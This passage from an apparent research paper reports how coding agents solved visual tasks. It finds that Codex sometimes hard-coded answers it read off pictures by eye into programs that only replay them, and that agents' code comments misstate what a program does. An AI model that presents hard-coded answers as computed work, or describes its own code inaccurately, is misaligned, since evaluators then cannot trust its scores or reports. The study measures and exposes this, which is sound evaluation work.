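In the first section's example of a row of growing circles, Codex chose the right candidate during its session and then wrote a program that only drew the choice. It did the same in a task about moving a figure through a grid of numbered cells. Codex measured the figure's position once, read the nine corner cells of the route off the picture by eye, and typed them into the program with comments giving the length of each stretch. The program erases the figure from its starting cell and redraws it at each point along the route, and the resulting video got full marks.

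The program doesn't show how Codex found the route. No line searches for a path or compares two routes, and the comments only explain a list of cells that is already the answer. The full session log doesn't help much, because looking at a picture is not a command and leaves no output. The route is in effect a direct answer from GPT-6 Astra, written into the program as that list.

The task was to deliver a video for one particular picture, so typing in the route is a legitimate and quick way to do it. But part of the agents' scores must then reflect how well the models see rather than anything their programs compute.

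To find out how common this is, the team took the 1,385 programs that had solved their own task and ran each on another picture from the same family. They called a program depictive if it took its answer from the new picture and propositional if it drew the old answer again. ViUniT similarly tests for programs that reach the right answer by luck, but the programs here may have no fault except that they work only once.

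On perception tasks, 67% of the programs were depictive, compared with 45% on transformation tasks, 33% on abstraction tasks (finding a rule) and 27% on tasks that need outside knowledge. Programs that redrew the old answer made up 28% of those for knowledge tasks, 26% for abstraction and only 6% for transformation. The rest, including 45% of the programs for knowledge tasks, fell between the two categories, for example because part of the answer carried over to the new picture.

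A "depictive" program can still fail on other pictures. The team included programs that crashed while measuring the new picture, because they were written to measure it. In a task to ring the second-largest circle, all 15 programs counted as depictive, but three crashed.

Overall, 61% of Claude Code's programs were depictive, compared with 35% of Codex's, although Codex scored higher. Even when an answer is typed in, the session log can show where it came from. Gemini CLI redrew the old answer in 17% of its programs, but it had usually obtained the numbers by running small scripts earlier in the session. Someone with the log could find and check those scripts, which is impossible for a route that Codex read off by eye.

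The words around the code can also mislead in the other direction, by making a program look less general than it is. In the circle task, Codex wrote that the answer was the medium-sized circle at the lower right, as if it had picked one by eye, but its program sorts the circles by area and takes the second. When run on a different picture with four filled circles, the program again ringed the correct one, even though a comment in the code still referred to "three filled circles".
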